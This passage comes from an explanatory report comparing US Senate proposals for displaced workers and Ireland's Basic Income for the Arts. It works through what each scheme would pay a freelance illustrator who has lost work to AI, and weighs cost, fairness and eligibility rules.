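The 2025 bill made no progress after its introduction that July, according to the tracking site Congress.wiki. In October 2026 Wyden released draft text for a successor, the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act*, whose Title IV again includes a Jobseeker Allowance. The Senate Finance Committee's announcement, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), describes the allowance as a way to ensure that nobody "falls through the cracks, including gig workers". It gives no amount, so the $250 figure may not apply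 to the new bill.

The successor would also add a program aimed directly at AI, called Transition Wages, which would give displaced workers up to 26 additional weeks of payments while they retrain (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). An illustrator who wanted to learn animation might benefit, given the growth in video work on Upwork. But a program limited to people displaced by technology has to determine who qualifies, and the illustrator has no layoff notice to use as evidence.

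Wyden's separate proposal would charge data center operators an excise tax to help pay for worker assistance. The money would come partly from the AI industry, and clients who hire freelancers would owe nothing extra.

Blake thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Senate where Democrats lacked a majority. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

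### Ireland's basic income for artists

Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts pays artists whether or not they have lost work. In the pilot that began in 2022, the government randomly selected 2,000 eligible applicants and paid each €325 a week. They could earn any amount from art or other work without losing the payment, and they did not have to look for a job.

The lottery also made the pilot a randomized trial, because researchers could follow a control group of eligible artists who had not been selected. Chance alone decided which group each artist was in, so any difference too large to be luck was probably due to the money. This is much stronger evidence than the surveys of DoorDash couriers, which covered only people who had joined. The results could still be biased, because artists reported many of them themselves and some in the control group may have been disappointed at missing out.

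The payment generally let artists spend more time on their art and produce more of it, according to Smithsonian magazine. They earned more from art and less from other jobs than the control group. They also had less financial stress and anxiety.

The official cost-benefit analysis estimated a return of €1.39 for every €1 invested, according to Particle's *Ireland Makes Artists’ Basic Income Permanent, Applications Open in May*. Most of that return is a money value placed on the artists' improved wellbeing, so all the other benefits together are worth less than 70 cents per euro invested. Counting wellbeing is reasonable, since improving people's lives is one purpose of public spending, but the government cannot use it to pay for the scheme.

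The trial measured how a steady income affects artists in general. It did not test whether the payment helps illustrators who have lost their clients to AI, or whether three years is long enough for them to find other work.

Ireland has now made the scheme permanent. The new round again pays 2,000 artists €325 a week for three years, then tapers the payment off over three months, according to the Government of Ireland's *Minister O’Donovan announces the New Basic Income for the Arts scheme*. Applications closed in May 2026, and the government planned to start payments before the end of the year. According to IrishCentral, artists selected this time are ineligible for the next three-year cycle, so nobody can rely on the money for more than half of a career.

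### What each scheme would pay the illustrator

The table compares a year's payments for the two working patterns in the AB 5 example, where the illustrator either finishes the six drawings in half the year or spreads them over all of it. The PUA figures use California's rates and assume that the program accepted AI as a qualifying reason and lasted all year. The Irish figures assume the same income and loss in euros. The percentages show how much of the lost 24,000 each payment would replace.

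| Scheme | Half the year without work | Steady work at half volume |
|---|---|---|
| PUA without the supplement | $11,700 (49%) | $5,400 (23%) |
| PUA with $300 a week extra | $19,500 (81%) | $21,000 (88%) |
| Jobseeker Allowance (2025 bill), normal times | $6,500 (27%) | $0 |
| Jobseeker Allowance (2025 bill), unemployment at 7.5% or more | $17,500 (73%) | $23,500 (98%) |
| Irish basic income, if selected | €16,900 (70%) | €16,900 (70%) |

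The flat supplement made PUA generous to people who lost only part of their income, because anyone who qualified for even a small benefit in a given week got the full supplement. When the supplement was $600, the steady illustrator would have had $1,166 a week including earnings, about a quarter more than before losing any work. Congress could justify that for a few months in an emergency, but it would be hard to defend in a permanent program.

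Ireland's payment is the simplest and does not depend on when the illustrator works. But it would also pay €16,900 a year to an illustrator who had lost no clients, and applicants can't count on being selected. If four eligible artists applied for each place, the average payment per applicant would be €4,225 a year, less than a fifth of the illustrator's loss.

### Cost, fairness and who counts as an artist

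Paying 2,000 Irish artists for a full year costs €33.8 million before administration. The Government of Ireland's *Minister O’Donovan invites applications for the New Basic Income for the Arts* gives a budget of €18.27 million for 2026, but that year includes only the start of the new payments. Even the full-year cost is small for a national government because the scheme turns most artists away. Paying all the eligible applicants in the example above would cost four times as much.

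The same €33.8 million could instead give €12,000 each to about 2,800 people who had each lost €24,000. That would be a better use of the money if the aim were to cushion AI displacement. But the Irish government aims to support the arts, and its approach means it doesn't have to judge anyone's losses.

The US allowance would be far larger, costing $6.5 billion for every million people who drew $250 a week for the full 26 weeks. Supporters can answer that employees already have this kind of protection and that the allowance stops after half a year. It is also easier to defend against the charge of favoring freelancers, because it covers other people without insurance on the same terms.

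That charge is harder to answer in Ireland. A call-center worker who loses a job to AI may wonder why a painter with plenty of commissions gets €325 a week. The usual reply is that the public benefits from art beyond what buyers pay for it, which is why governments already give artists grants. Peter Power of Ireland's National Campaign for the Arts welcomed the scheme as a "landmark commitment" to the country's arts industries. Public benefit is a reason to fund art, but it does not show that artists deserve more protection from AI than anyone else.

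The scheme also has to determine who counts as an artist. Applicants must supply three approved proofs of professional practice, according to the Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts Scheme 2026-2029 Guidelines for Application*. The scheme excludes amateur and aspiring artists and has separate rules for recent graduates, according to the government's Q&A document, *Basic Income for the Arts Scheme 2026*. Visual Artists Ireland says that recipients must register as self-employed and file a yearly tax return, and that the government will publish their names and carry out audits.

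Passing these checks is easier than proving a loss of work, because an illustrator can produce published drawings and old invoices. But the checks can miss people hurt by AI. A copywriter who wrote product descriptions, or a translator of legal contracts, would probably struggle to pass as an artist, although both trades are more exposed to language models than painting is. Someone who lost nearly all their commissions two years ago may also find it harder to prove they still have an active practice.

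Means-tested aid has a different drawback, which is that it discourages people from taking the work that remains. An illustrator on the Jobseeker Allowance who earned an extra $100 in a week would lose up to $75 of benefit and owe about $15 in Social Security and Medicare taxes, leaving as little as $10 before income tax. Some would turn the work down or fail to report it. The Irish payment has no such effect, because recipients keep it however much they earn.

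Unlike a levy or a minimum fee, public income support for freelancers does not make their work more expensive for clients, and could even make it cheaper. An illustrator receiving €325 a week might accept €3,500 for a drawing that used to cost €4,000, in which case part of the support would in effect go to the client. Or the illustrator might use the security to turn down a badly paid job repairing AI images. Which happens more often probably depends on how many other illustrators are competing for the commission. Illustrators without the payment would have to compete with any lower prices.
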